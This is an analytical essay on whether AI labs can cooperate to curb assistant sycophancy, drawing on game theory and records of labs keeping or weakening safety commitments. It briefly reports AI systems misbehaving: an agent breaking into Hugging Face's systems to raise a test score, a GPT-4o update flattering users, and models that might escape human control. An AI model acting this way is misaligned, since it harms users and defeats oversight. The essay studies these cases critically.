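Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The labs don't need punishments to keep the agreement, but each must be confident enough that the other will comply. If p is the chance that the rival complies, a lab does at least as well by complying when 10p + 3(1 − p) is at least 9p + 6(1 − p), or when p is at least 75%.

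Products that support good reasoning fit this case only if demand meets two conditions. A lab that switches to flattery must end up worse off when every other lab's assistant challenges its users. A lab whose assistant challenges users must also be worse off when all the others flatter, because otherwise it would offer that assistant without any agreement. What users want from one assistant must therefore depend on what the others are like.

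Breaking the agreement could pay less as more labs keep it. People who have only known agreeable assistants might think the first blunt one was faulty, but after a year of blunt ones they might find flattery creepy. This is a guess that nobody seems to have tested. Public tests might also matter more as labs join, because a score means little to customers until most labs have one. A school system or an app store might start to require a standard once enough products met it. The best example is a shared collection of notes on misleading claims, which becomes more useful with every lab that contributes.

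For personal advice, by contrast, the evidence suggests that a lab could gain by breaking the agreement. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering answers more highly and trusted them more. The experiments didn't test what people would choose if every other assistant were frank, so a stag hunt is still possible, but the results give no reason to expect one. Coding tools for businesses are a third case, because a lab wants them to be accurate whatever its rivals do.

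### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, has the most useful checklist. It addresses the concern that companies in a hurry would neglect safety, but its reasoning applies to any promise that costs money. A company compares what it expects from cooperating with what it expects from defecting, given how likely it thinks the other company is to cooperate. Five factors can change which option looks better.

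| Condition | Meaning | Figure in the first table |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each lab expects the others to comply | None (it is the probability p) |
| Shared upside | Labs do well if all comply | 10 |
| Low exposure | A lab loses little by complying alone | 3 |
| Low advantage | A lab gains little by breaking the agreement alone | 16 |
| Shared downside | Labs do badly if all break it | 6 |

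How much trust matters depends on the profits. In the stag hunt, raising the profit from complying alone from 3 to 5 reduces how sure a lab must be that its rival will comply from 75% to 50%. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, trust makes no difference, because a lab that is certain its rival will comply still earns more by breaking the agreement. Meetings and friendly statements between chief executives therefore do little unless something also changes the profits.

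Askell and colleagues note that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. In the two-lab example, suppose each lab either uses the grim trigger or breaks the agreement at once, and both have a discount factor of 0.95. If both use the grim trigger, each earns a total of 200 in today's money. A lab that breaks the agreement against a trusting rival gets 130 and the rival gets 117, while two labs that both break it get 120 each. Complying is then the better choice if a lab thinks there is at least a 4% chance that its rival will comply. If uncertainty about the future lowers the effective discount factor to 0.71, that threshold rises to 43%. Uncertainty therefore makes labs both more tempted to cheat and more dependent on trusting each other.

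An agreement on product direction exposes a lab to fairly little risk. A lab that tries a franker assistant and loses users can reverse the change in its next update, whereas a lab that falls behind in a technological race may not catch up. But labs also have little to lose if they all break the agreement. A serious accident caused by one company's AI might turn the public against all of them, while the harm from flattery falls mainly on users, who often like it.

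Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out some complications. Real cooperation comes in degrees, companies may defect without meaning to, and it may be unclear whether a company has kept to an agreement. These are bigger problems for a promise about flattery than for a promise to run a particular safety test. Askell and colleagues also assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, though they find this implausible and say that treating companies this way could make it true.

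### What the race models assume

Many people's picture of competition between AI labs comes from models of a race. In a well-known early model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, the result is a disaster, which is worth nothing to anyone.

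The teams also differ in what they want, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Here e is enmity, n is the number of teams, and µ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks.

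With µ at 1 and enmity at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, they take no risks. More surprisingly, if two teams with enmity at 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival reduces safety to stay ahead.

This seems to contradict Stigler, who argued that information helps firms keep an agreement. But in a race that happens only once, a firm that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Stigler's firms will compete again, so learning that a rival has kept its promise gives them a reason to keep their own.

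Most of the race model's assumptions don't hold for product direction. Competition over assistants has no finish line, and several labs can sell them side by side for years. Flattering users doesn't get a model built any sooner. The labs also have many chances to respond to each other, which makes cooperation easier than in a one-time race. But labs in the race model have a reason for restraint that they lack when choosing product direction, because the winner itself suffers if its AI goes wrong.

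In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a safety threshold rises at a steady rate, and once the leading firm's capability passes it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is high enough, constant racing is no longer a stable outcome. At moderate risk, the firms could settle into either racing or a safe pace. At low risk, they can't sustain the safe pace. A flattering chatbot exposes its maker to no such disaster, so fear of one might sustain an agreement on pace but wouldn't help sustain an agreement to limit flattery.

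A more basic difficulty may be that, leaving risk aside, both sides earn more when neither cooperates. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who both act unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who both act safely earn 1 each. Game theorists call this deadlock, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma both players do better if both cooperate. The game becomes a dilemma only because unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Over a whole game, two safe players can expect to earn 59 each, and two unsafe players 68 each before allowing for that risk. Safety is the better joint choice once the risk exceeds about 13%.

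Flattery could be a deadlock too. If every lab stopped flattering users, some people might use assistants less, and the industry would lose that business altogether. The figures of 10 for keeping the agreement and 6 after its collapse are reasonable only if something outweighs this loss. Customers might pay more for advice they can trust, or labs might avoid regulation and lawsuits over bad advice. Such lawsuits most closely resemble the accumulated risk in the experiment, since a lab could profit from flattery for years and then owe damages all at once.

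If nothing outweighs the loss, better monitoring won't help, because labs that care only about profit would be happy to see the agreement collapse.

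## How well have AI companies kept their joint promises?

No group of labs has made a firm promise about product direction, so the nearest evidence comes from joint promises about safety and misleading information. Companies have mostly kept the ones that required little of them, were easy for outsiders to see, or were already in their interest, though part of that pattern comes from how researchers measure compliance.

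### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies made the eight White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

The commitments don't specify what a company must do to fulfil them, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. For instance, the promise to study risks to society became four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The researchers then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. A company got a point if its documents showed that it met the indicator, and nothing if they didn't or if the researchers found no documents.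 Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The companies' 16 published scores average 52.5% of the available points, slightly less than the 53% and 54% given in the paper. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

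Scores also varied widely from one promise to another.

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report what models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangers | 35% |
| Use AI to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Encourage outsiders to find and report flaws | 34% |
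| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |

The paper also gives a figure of 23% for model weights, apparently because it scores one company, Palantir, in two different ways.

### What the scores can't show

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A low score can therefore mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence of it. Companies are especially likely to withhold details of how they protect model weights, since those details could help someone steal them.

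High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but only eight made models that generate either, and most of the others had nothing to label. The eight that made such models still averaged 84%, and most of the shortfall was due to Apple, which scored zero.

Inflection, a chatbot company that signed in 2023, shows both problems. It scored 100% for labelling and zero for protecting its weights. In January 2025, two weeks after the study's cut-off, it wrote to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, that it had no formal watermarking system yet, but that it encrypted its weights and let only staff who had passed extra background checks handle them. If that was true, its score was too high for labelling and too low for protecting its weights.

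Wang and colleagues also gave a company credit for a helpful step even if its other actions undermined that step. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

More fundamentally, the scores can't show whether the promises changed anything. In its letter to the Brennan Center, Google listed its work on society's greatest challenges, including a weather-forecasting model, a map of a piece of the human brain that drew on ten years of research, and AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules. Google would surely have done most of this work without a promise to the White House.

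The promise on society's greatest challenges is the only one of the eight about product direction. Companies averaged 35% on it across three indicators: research on the challenges, education and training for students and workers, and help for citizens to understand AI. Anthropic scored zero on all three despite coming second overall. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, the indicator closest to epistemic support.

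That last result looks too harsh. Microsoft told the Brennan Center that it and OpenAI had funded a programme, launched in 2024, to teach older Americans to use AI safely and judge information critically. The programme's guide went out to a community of 500,000 people. The programme seems to be what the clause asked for, so the researchers either missed it or applied a stricter test than the wording suggests.

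### Why some companies scored better

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, compared with about 40% for the other companies. Early signatories also scored higher, but six of the first seven are the Forum's members, so this is almost the same finding. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, no better than the weakest of the companies that joined in September 2023.

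The Forum may have helped its members comply, since it publishes technical guidance partly for that purpose. But the commitments also suited members better than non-members. Palantir, which mostly supplies software that helps customers use other companies' models, told the Brennan Center that most of the commitments were meant for companies that develop foundation models. Wang and colleagues recommend writing different commitments for different kinds of company. An agreement on product direction would also need to vary by company, because a promise about how a chatbot talks to people means little to a firm without a chatbot.

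A later safety promise was easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. It found many of the commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them. A company could therefore keep its promise to publish a framework without committing to much.

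### The Munich accord on elections

The 2024 Munich accord is closer to epistemic support, because it was meant to protect voters from deception. Its signatories made eight promises, which included developing labels and detection tools for AI-generated content, assessing their models for election risks, telling the public what they were doing and teaching people to recognise fakes.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined how 27 signatories of the accord had followed through. About 85% of the companies gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half sent the update that the accord's website invited for September, and only 12 replied when the Brennan Center asked for more information in December. On average, the reports covered two-thirds of the accord's eight promises. One of the eight was transparency,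 so a company that reported nothing broke at least that promise.

The Brennan Center accepted the companies' statements as true because the accord gave outsiders no way to check them. Its methods appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), shows that the ratings depended heavily on what companies submitted. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that hadn't submitted a report. Google got a "met" for public education based on its letter to Warner, which described election information panels and a €25 million investment, but only a "partially met" for its website update, which covered the subject in general terms.

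Some replies said little about elections. The Brennan Center had asked Amazon about the Munich accord by name, but Amazon's reply (Schrantz, 2025) described the company's security, testing and watermarks without mentioning elections. X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but did not explain what those teams did.

Microsoft's reply was much more specific. The company had trained more than 3,000 people in over 20 countries to deal with deceptive AI content. Its American advertising campaign had appeared on screens more than 30 million times and produced about 20,000 visits to official election websites, or about one for every 1,500 appearances. These figures are good evidence of effort, but they don't show how many voters got better at spotting fakes.

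The 2024 election results don't show whether the accord worked. The Brennan Center acknowledged that there was no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation changed the result of any major election that year. The companies' precautions may have helped, or the threat may have been smaller than people feared.

The wording also made compliance easy. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggested that the vague terms had probably helped to attract a wide range of companies. It also quoted Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, who said the companies had a "vested interest" in keeping their tools from undermining elections.

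A promise to help voters would have required more of the labs. Google told the Brennan Center that it had restricted the kinds of election questions its Gemini assistant would answer. This is a sensible way to avoid spreading falsehoods, but it makes the assistant less useful to someone deciding how to vote. If labs agree only to prevent harm, refusing to discuss a subject may be the easiest way to comply.

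### The EU's disinformation code

The closest precedent for an agreement on product direction is the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation. It began in 2018, and a stronger version followed in 2022. It covers social networks, search engines and online advertising more than chatbots, but its signatories include Google, Meta and Microsoft. Several of its measures concern product features, such as those that show users fact-checkers' findings or help them judge whether a source is trustworthy.

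The code has 128 measures, grouped under 44 commitments, and each company chooses which to accept for each of its services. Companies then report on their own progress.

X was the first big platform to leave the code. It joined in 2022 as Twitter and withdrew in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought it. The Verge Today reported that the EU had already criticised X's first progress report as "short of data" and lacking any information on its work with fact-checkers. EU officials warned that Musk was "not off the hook", because the Digital Services Act, then coming into force, would apply to X whether or not it had signed the code.

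The other companies stayed, but their performance was patchy. *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025) evaluated how Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok performed in the first half of 2024. *Big Tech isn't doing enough to fight disinformation, EU body says* (Desmarais, 2025) reported that the evaluation found a "clear gap" between the companies' commitments and the evidence that they had met them.

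It's even harder to tell whether the code reduced disinformation. *Before & After* (2024) looked at whether advertisements disappeared from disinformation websites after the 2022 version, as the code intended. But it didn't track ordinary websites for comparison, so it can't separate the code's effect from that of other changes in online advertising.

In January 2025 the remaining companies cut back their commitments. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that also signed the code, compared the measures accepted in 2022 and 2025 for 11 services, including Google Search, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. Its *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* found that the average fell from about 77 measures per service to 53, a drop of 31%, though the cuts were very uneven.

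| Subject | Average measures per service, 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working with fact-checkers | 6.6 | 2.4 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 9.5 | 4.3 | −55% |
| Supporting researchers | 7.5 | 3.5 | −52% |
| Helping users | 10.0 | 6.7 | −33% |
| Monitoring the code | 12.3 | 10.0 | −19% |
| Running a public transparency website | 14.0 | 12.3 | −12% |
| Taking part in a permanent taskforce | 6.0 | 5.7 | −5% |

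Companies were much more willing to keep attending meetings and publishing reports than to keep showing users fact-checks. Google dropped all the fact-checking measures for Search and YouTube, calling them neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable". Microsoft's LinkedIn also dropped them all, saying they were out of proportion to its risks, even though its own assessment had rated the risk from election misinformation as high.

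At least one company cut a product feature as well as its promises. Google used to show summaries of fact-checkers' verdicts in its search results, but it had removed them by September 2025, according to EFCSN's *The moment of truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, a review by a European network of fact-checkers. The network has an interest in such features, but readers can confirm the removal without relying on its judgement.

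### Why the companies cut back

This happened as the EU was about to turn the voluntary code into a benchmark for judging whether large platforms comply with the Digital Services Act. Independent auditors would check each year whether companies had kept the promises they had chosen to make. Euronews (2025) reported that signing would not earn a company a presumption of innocence. The companies therefore had good reason to drop any promise they doubted they could keep.

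They may still have made the promises in good faith. LinkedIn complained that terms such as "media literacy" and "critical thinking" were too vague to audit, and a careful lawyer might well refuse to sign them once a regulator could use them. But Democracy Reporting International replied that the code's measures came with detailed indicators and were easier to audit than the law's general duties. Google, Microsoft and TikTok had a better excuse for dropping the measures on political advertising, because they had banned it, but they could still have agreed to report on how well they enforced the bans.

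Politics may also have played a part. Two weeks before the EU published the reduced promises, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programmes in the United States. Democracy Reporting International expected the incoming American administration to oppose European regulation. Because these events coincided, nobody can say how much of the retreat was due to the coming audits.

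X's departure alone didn't break the agreement. The other companies waited about 20 months before making their cuts. Under a grim trigger strategy, they would have abandoned their promises as soon as X left. TikTok adopted a milder version of that rule in 2025, when it kept some promises to fact-checkers on condition that other companies with similar services did the same. Meta kept most of its own fact-checking promises but said it would review them. If Meta had dropped its promises, TikTok would have been free to drop its conditional ones too.

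A company that drops fact-checking may still help users judge what is true in other ways. X moved towards Community Notes, and Meta was planning something similar. An agreement that requires a particular tool may penalize a company for switching to one that works as well or better. The EU now partly addresses this by letting large platforms refuse a measure in the code, though they are expected by law to show that their alternative is at least as effective.

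The new rules took effect in July 2025. Digital Watch's *Digital Services Act disinformation signatories publish first 2026 reports* describes the yearly audits that now apply. A year later, the rules had not satisfied fact-checkers. In *Accountability in name only*, Botan (2026) judged that the transparency the code promised "remains largely unfulfilled" and that the code left fact-checkers shut out of the system they were supposed to support.

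### The White House Accord of September 2026

The most recent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the Trump administration's term for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign it, though both had made the 2023 commitments.

The two-page accord asks companies that train and deploy leading models to set up four layers of control, Mascellino reports. The company must monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially with regard to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team must check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator must check it independently. A committee of independent board members must oversee the whole arrangement and make sure the company fixes any problems.

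The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says governments might eventually turn the measures into law, but for now it sets no penalties.

It originally had no dates either, but on 3 December the White House announced several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by the end of December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by the end of January 2027. The commitment on the board committees is weaker. The companies "will aim to" convene them by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

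None of these deadlines has passed, so the accord has no record of compliance yet. The December deadlines will probably be easy to meet, because hiring an auditor is visible and costs little compared with training a model. But the timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish, and none of the deadlines requires anyone to publish the findings.

The accord covers internal controls and audits but not product direction. A lab's duty to check that its models behave as intended might include checking for sycophancy, but only if the companies interpret it that way. The regular meetings may be more useful, because signatories could discuss a shared test for sycophancy there without negotiating a new agreement.

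### Did companies keep only the easy promises?

Wang and colleagues' indicators allow a rough test. Every company met two of them, by reporting what its models could do and by joining a forum for sharing safety practices. Reporting a model's abilities is also a form of advertising, and joining a forum requires little of a company. Only seven companies belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared such information with the government. Scores were therefore much lower for sharing information than for joining a forum.

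Other results fit less well. Protecting model weights is clearly in a lab's interest, yet it had the lowest score. The most likely explanation is that companies do more of it than they disclose. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws is fairly cheap for a large company and easy to publicise, yet eight of the 16 companies scored zero on that promise. Some may dislike inviting strangers to find embarrassing faults.

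The role of visibility is also hard to test with these scores, because the researchers could count only what companies had made visible. The Munich evaluation has the same weakness. The EU figures are better evidence because the companies themselves declared which promises they were dropping, so nobody had to interpret their silence. Companies retained most of the procedural promises but dropped many of those that affected their products or opened their data to outsiders. However, these figures record what companies were willing to promise under the threat of audits, which may differ from what they had been doing.

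On this record, labs would probably keep a promise to take a shared public test and publish the results, at least while the results made them look good. They would be much more likely to break a promise to make their assistants flatter users less, because it is expensive to keep and hard for outsiders to check.

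## What happens to a promise when rivals pull ahead?

Companies had to declare which parts of the EU's disinformation code they were dropping. AI labs usually weaken their own promises less visibly, by revising policies that they write themselves and can change at will. Most of the documented cases concern safety, and none involves an agreement between labs. But they show what a lab does when keeping a promise puts it at a disadvantage, and two changes from 2025 relate more closely to what products are for.

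### How promises weaken

Companies can weaken a promise simply by letting its deadline pass. Those that made the Seoul promise on safety frameworks had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to keep it, but eight still had no framework late that year.

A lab can also remove a deadline before it arrives. Anthropic groups its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, with stricter measures for more capable models. It had promised to work out the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, saying that it added needless complexity, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into force that May, so the tests for ASL-4 would have been due around then.

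Outsiders are less likely to notice a lab redefining a term in a promise than dropping the promise outright. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and the new version excluded sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from people using clever prompts to get past a model's safeguards, which doesn't require stealing the weights. That may well be right, but the company made the standard easier to meet in the same month that it first had to meet it.

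Some labs' promises include a competitor clause, which lets the lab relax the promise if a rival releases a comparable system without similar safeguards. No lab appears to have publicly invoked one. In the best-documented retreat, Anthropic turned a firm rule into an aim before it needed to use its clause. It feared having to pause while less careful rivals carried on, but acknowledged that this "has not yet arisen".

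### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first policy of its kind from any company. Williams and Freund trace how it changed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in London. Anthropic once described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, it would pause. Over the next three years, Anthropic made that promise depend more and more on its rivals' conduct.

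| Version | When Anthropic would pause | How rivals' conduct mattered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Whenever its models outran the required safeguards | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | The same | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | No general promise | It would delay if it had a clear lead, or if all relevant rivals had strong safety measures |
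| July 2026 | No general promise, but it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases | The same |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, report on its models' risks every three to six months, and publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". More demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop theft by most governments, became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

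Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay apply only to the most capable future models. The first, to delay while it has a clear lead, no longer applies once it loses that lead. The second, to match careful competitors, requires strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make a convincing case for its models' safety, so a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it. Neither promise covers a close race that includes a reckless company, which is probably when a pause would be hardest and most useful. If every lab promised only to match the others, each could wait indefinitely for someone else to go first.

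Anthropic promised to make a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard a competitor uses, if it could do so at similar or lower cost. The promise doesn't oblige it to delay anything, but Williams and Freund think it could encourage labs to compete on safety.

Anthropic also redefined an important threshold in the new version. It had promised that once a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers, the company would make a case that it had dealt with the risks. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one, and Anthropic dropped the promise to make that case. The company revised the threshold twice more, in April and July, according to the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The threshold now doesn't count as crossed if AI is greatly speeding up research but other obstacles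 keep overall progress from accelerating. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answers

Anthropic presented the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", in remarks quoted by Futurism. He added that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

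Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the policy. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a longer laboratory trial hadn't shown that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that American politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the measures implied by the old policy might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest of its own security levels "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

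Williams and Freund say the old rule may also have discouraged candour. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, so the company had a reason not to declare it. An agreement on product direction could create the same problem if a lab judged how sycophantic its own models were and a bad score delayed its next release.

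The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that admitting the change was better than quietly breaking the rule later. But he thought Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other. His strongest evidence is what Anthropic's staff had said. When someone complained that the first policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read it. Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic, recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

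Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed for revision, and that the competitor clause had existed in some form from the beginning. Habryka himself thought the old policy was unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it, but he also wanted people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. This seems the fairest view, because a company can have good reasons to break a promise and still deserve less trust the next time, particularly if it benefited from people believing the promise was firm.

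Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable. They gave Anthropic credit for keeping its existing safeguards and for reporting on models it uses only internally, and they doubted it would ever have paused under the old policy. But they noted that the company still sets its own goals and grades its own progress, and argued that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

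They also worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. By July 2026 such weakening was widespread, though Anthropic's example may not have caused it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described that month's AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+.

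The institute chose several reviewers who were already worried about advanced AI, and the grades rest largely on public documents. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable than the grades, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new policies.

### When matching a rival makes things worse

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, GovAI, October 2025) examined the safety frameworks of 13 organisations before Anthropic's rewrite. At least six, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's were the clearest, while Microsoft's and Amazon's only hinted at this by comparing their models with other tools already available.

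OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, has the most conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable ones, and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also admit the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Anthropic's clause at the time required it to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others did. It removed that sentence in September, but still said certain safeguards are worth much less to society if only some companies use them.

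These clauses rest on the reasonable idea that guarding one model may achieve little if a terrorist can already get help from an unguarded one. To act on this, a lab has to establish that a rival's model is dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching those weaker safeguards wouldn't add to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that labs can reliably do any of this. When Anthropic released its own Claude Opus 4, it wasn't even sure whether the model had crossed the company's threshold. Rivals also keep many of their safeguards secret.

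A lab that matches a rival's lower standard can raise the total risk even if it has the facts about the rival right. A terrorist may not know about the rival's unguarded model, may find it hard to use, or may get more help from two models than from one. The risk of models acting on their own can also add up. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%.

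The argument for matching a rival is weakest where harm grows with the number of users, as it does with bad health advice and flattery. Suppose a rival's assistant flatters 50 million people, and one in a hundred, or 500,000, makes a damaging decision as a result. If a lab with 200 million users copies the rival, the total rises to 2.5 million. So a competitor clause that might be defensible for weapons information would be a poor fit for an agreement on product direction, even though losing users to a flattering rival is what would make a lab want one.

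Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which such clauses could erode standards across an industry. One defector could trigger a rapid fall, because each company that relaxes its safeguards gives the others grounds to relax theirs. Standards could also decline gradually, as companies accept increases in risk that each look small. Ten successive increases of 10% multiply a risk by about 2.6. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows this process but doesn't prevent it, because a standard slightly above a rival's very low one is still far below where OpenAI started.

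A lab that relaxes its safeguards may also be taking a legal risk. If it has recognised a danger and taken precautions, it can hardly argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

### Weapons and persuasion

Google's weapons pledge bears more directly on what products are for, because it ruled out certain uses no matter how safe the product was. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both exclusions from its published principles on 4 February 2025.

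James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two of Google's senior executives, cited global competition for leadership in AI as the reason for revising the company's pledge. They argued that democracies should lead and that companies and governments should work together on national security. OpenAI had already dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta had opened its models to American defence agencies that November. Google's pledge had lasted almost seven years, but for much of that time armies had bought little of the AI that Google sold. Google revised the pledge once the market was large and its rivals had entered it.

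OpenAI's change is closer to epistemic support. Under its December 2023 safety framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, the danger that a model could convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. It promised not to release a model that still rated "high" in any category after safeguards. On 15 April 2025, it removed persuasion from the list.

OpenAI said the framework should cover only severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion didn't meet the definition. It would rely instead on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of misuse. The evidence gives OpenAI's view of persuasion some support, since eight weeks of covert argument barely moved the voters whom Velez and colleagues studied. But single open conversations moved opinions a good deal. The change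 also removed a firm limit, so OpenAI could now release a highly persuasive model without breaking its own framework.

Ten days after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk, it released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter its users. The old persuasion tests probably wouldn't have caught the problem, because they measured how well a model could change people's minds, while GPT-4o was agreeing with them. Flattery also influences what users believe, but OpenAI didn't yet have a release test for it.

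### The slowdown of autumn 2026

The events of 2026 show that labs can also become more cautious. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development if necessary. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

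Labs have sometimes slowed down alone. An AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that such temporary changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading labs instead of ad hoc decisions.

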